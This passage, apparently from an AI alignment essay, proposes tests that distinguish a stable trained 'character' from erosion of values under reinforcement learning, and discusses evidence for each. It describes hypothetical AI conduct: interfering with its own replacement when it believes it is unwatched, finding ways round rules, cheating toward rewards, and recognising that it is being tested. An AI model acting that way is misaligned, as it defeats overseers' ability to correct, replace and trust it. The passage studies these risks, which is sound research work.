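| Train on profit with every known loophole closed | Honesty stays the same | Honesty falls anyway |
| Give the same character training to more capable models | They break rules less often | They find more ways round the rules |
| Replace an agent in the middle of a task, when it believes that nobody is watching | It hands over the work | It gets in the way |
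| Change how the developers describe cheating during training | Conduct elsewhere changes to fit the new description | Conduct follows the rewards, whatever the description |

Khursheed and colleagues ran a short version of the first test, and their result supports erosion. Jose and Stastny's success with inoculation prompting supports the character hypothesis on the last test. The third test is probably the most useful for the argument about superintelligence, because it could reveal a trend while models are still weak enough to control. Researchers would have to vary ability and the amount of reinforcement learning separately to make that test fair, since developers usually increase both at once.

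The fourth test comes closest to what people fear, but a capable model might realise that it was being tested. Interfering with the handover would be strong evidence that its role had not held, but a smooth handover would be weaker evidence that it had. Someone who expects a sudden change at a high level of ability could accept any number of good results from present models without changing their view. To make that view testable, they would need to say roughly what AI systems will be able to do when the change comes, and what should start to go wrong first.
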